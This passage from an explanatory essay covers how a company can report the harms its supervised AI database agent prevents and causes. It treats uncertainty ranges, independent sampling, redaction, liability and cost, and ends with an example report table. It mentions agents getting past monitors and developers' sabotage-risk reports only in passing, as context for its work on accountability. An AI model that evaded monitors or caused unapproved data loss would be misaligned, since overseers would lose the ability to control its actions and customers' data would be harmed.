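Estimates need ranges. Suppose the company's engineers replay the 500 blocked actions but can't be sure which ones staff would have noticed and corrected. They put the number of prevented harms at 60, with a range of 40 to 80, and the number of rescues at 30, with a range of 20 to 40. With 20 harms caused, the net reduction is 40, with a range of 20 to 60. Without supervisors it would be 10, and if the two errors are independent, the range is

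$$10 \pm \sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx -12 \text{ to } 32.$$

The company can be fairly confident that the supervised agent reduces harm, but it doesn't know whether the agent would do so unsupervised. Anyone deciding whether to remove the supervisors needs to see that uncertainty.

Outsiders should be able to draw their own random sample of cases and check it. They could take 100 of the 500 blocked actions and judge independently what each would have done. Finding harms that the company left out is harder. If a reviewer examines 300 random tasks and finds no unreported harm, as many as 1 percent of all tasks, or 1,000, could still contain one. So the reviewer should also sample records where harms are likely to leave traces, such as restored backups, refunds and customer complaints. The company keeps these for other reasons, so it's less likely to have shaped them to suit the report.

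### What such a report costs

Companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential. A description of how an agent got past a monitor could help people or other agents do the same. According to rud.is, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report to keep them out of search engines and training data. Customers' files also have to stay private.

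Outside reviewers can reduce this problem by reading what the public can't. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from a pilot risk report because it could assist misuse or was commercially sensitive, but gave the full version to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but it has less reason than a developer to hide a failure. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold totals, because the numbers 60, 20 and 30 don't identify any customer or reveal how to defeat a monitor.

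Legal liability is a more serious obstacle. If the company writes that its agent caused 20 harms, customers who lost data will quote it in court. Its lawyers may prefer the term "operator error", or advise engineers not to investigate too closely. The company can reduce the risk by stating that "caused" refers to a comparison with staff and isn't a finding of legal fault, though a court may disregard this. Lawmakers could help by limiting the use of voluntary reports as evidence, at least for rescues and near misses, where nobody has a loss to claim for. The case for protecting reports of actual harms is weaker, since victims may need the information to get compensation. Hiding failures can also be expensive, as it was for Cruise.

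The work also takes time. If replaying a blocked action takes half an hour, replaying 500 takes 250 hours. Investigating 60 harms and 30 rescues at four hours each takes another 360. The total is 610 hours, or nearly four months of one engineer's time. A company spending $200,000 a year on supervisors can afford that, but a small one may not be able to. The British framework allows for this by suggesting that small claims can go to an organization's own audit committee instead of the national panel. A small AI company could similarly investigate a random sample of its blocks and rescues and report wider ranges, but it should still investigate every serious harm.

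The British framework warns that savings figures are open to manipulation when they bring rewards such as more funding, and it advises against tying a team's budget to any one fraud measure. If the company's engineers earned a bonus for each prevented harm, they would have a reason to count doubtful blocks, or even to leave a hazard in place for the agent to catch.

### A one-page report

The template below is filled in for the example. Details that the example didn't specify, such as dates and the largest losses, are invented.

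| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and period | Database agent, January to December |
| Date of definitions | December 10 of the previous year, unchanged since |
| What counts as a harm | Customer data lost, exposed, or unavailable for more than an hour |
| Comparison cases | Staff doing the same tasks without the agent; the same agent without supervisors |
| Attribution rule | The agent prevented a harm if staff alone would have caused it, and caused a harm if staff alone would not have |
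| Exposure | 100,000 tasks, of which 5,000 involved deleting data |
| Harms that happened | 60, of which staff alone would also have caused 40 |
| Harms caused by the agent | 20, all approved by a supervisor; in 14 cases the approval prompt didn't show the dangerous step |
| Harms prevented by the agent | 60 (range 40 to 80), from replays of 500 blocked actions |
| Rescues by supervisors | 30 (range 20 to 40), from replays of refused actions |
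| Harms caused by supervisors | None found |
| Net reduction with supervisors | 40 (range 20 to 60) |
| Net reduction without supervisors | 10 (range −12 to 32) |
| Most serious cases | Prevented: deletion of 80,000 customer records. Caused: nine-hour outage for 300 customers |
| Outside check | University researchers drew 100 blocked actions and 100 restored backups at random. They disagreed with the company about six blocks and found one unreported harm, which the totals now include |
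| Known gaps | Exposed data that nobody has noticed; harms to customers who didn't complain |
| Decision supported | Continue with supervisors. The evidence does not support removing them |
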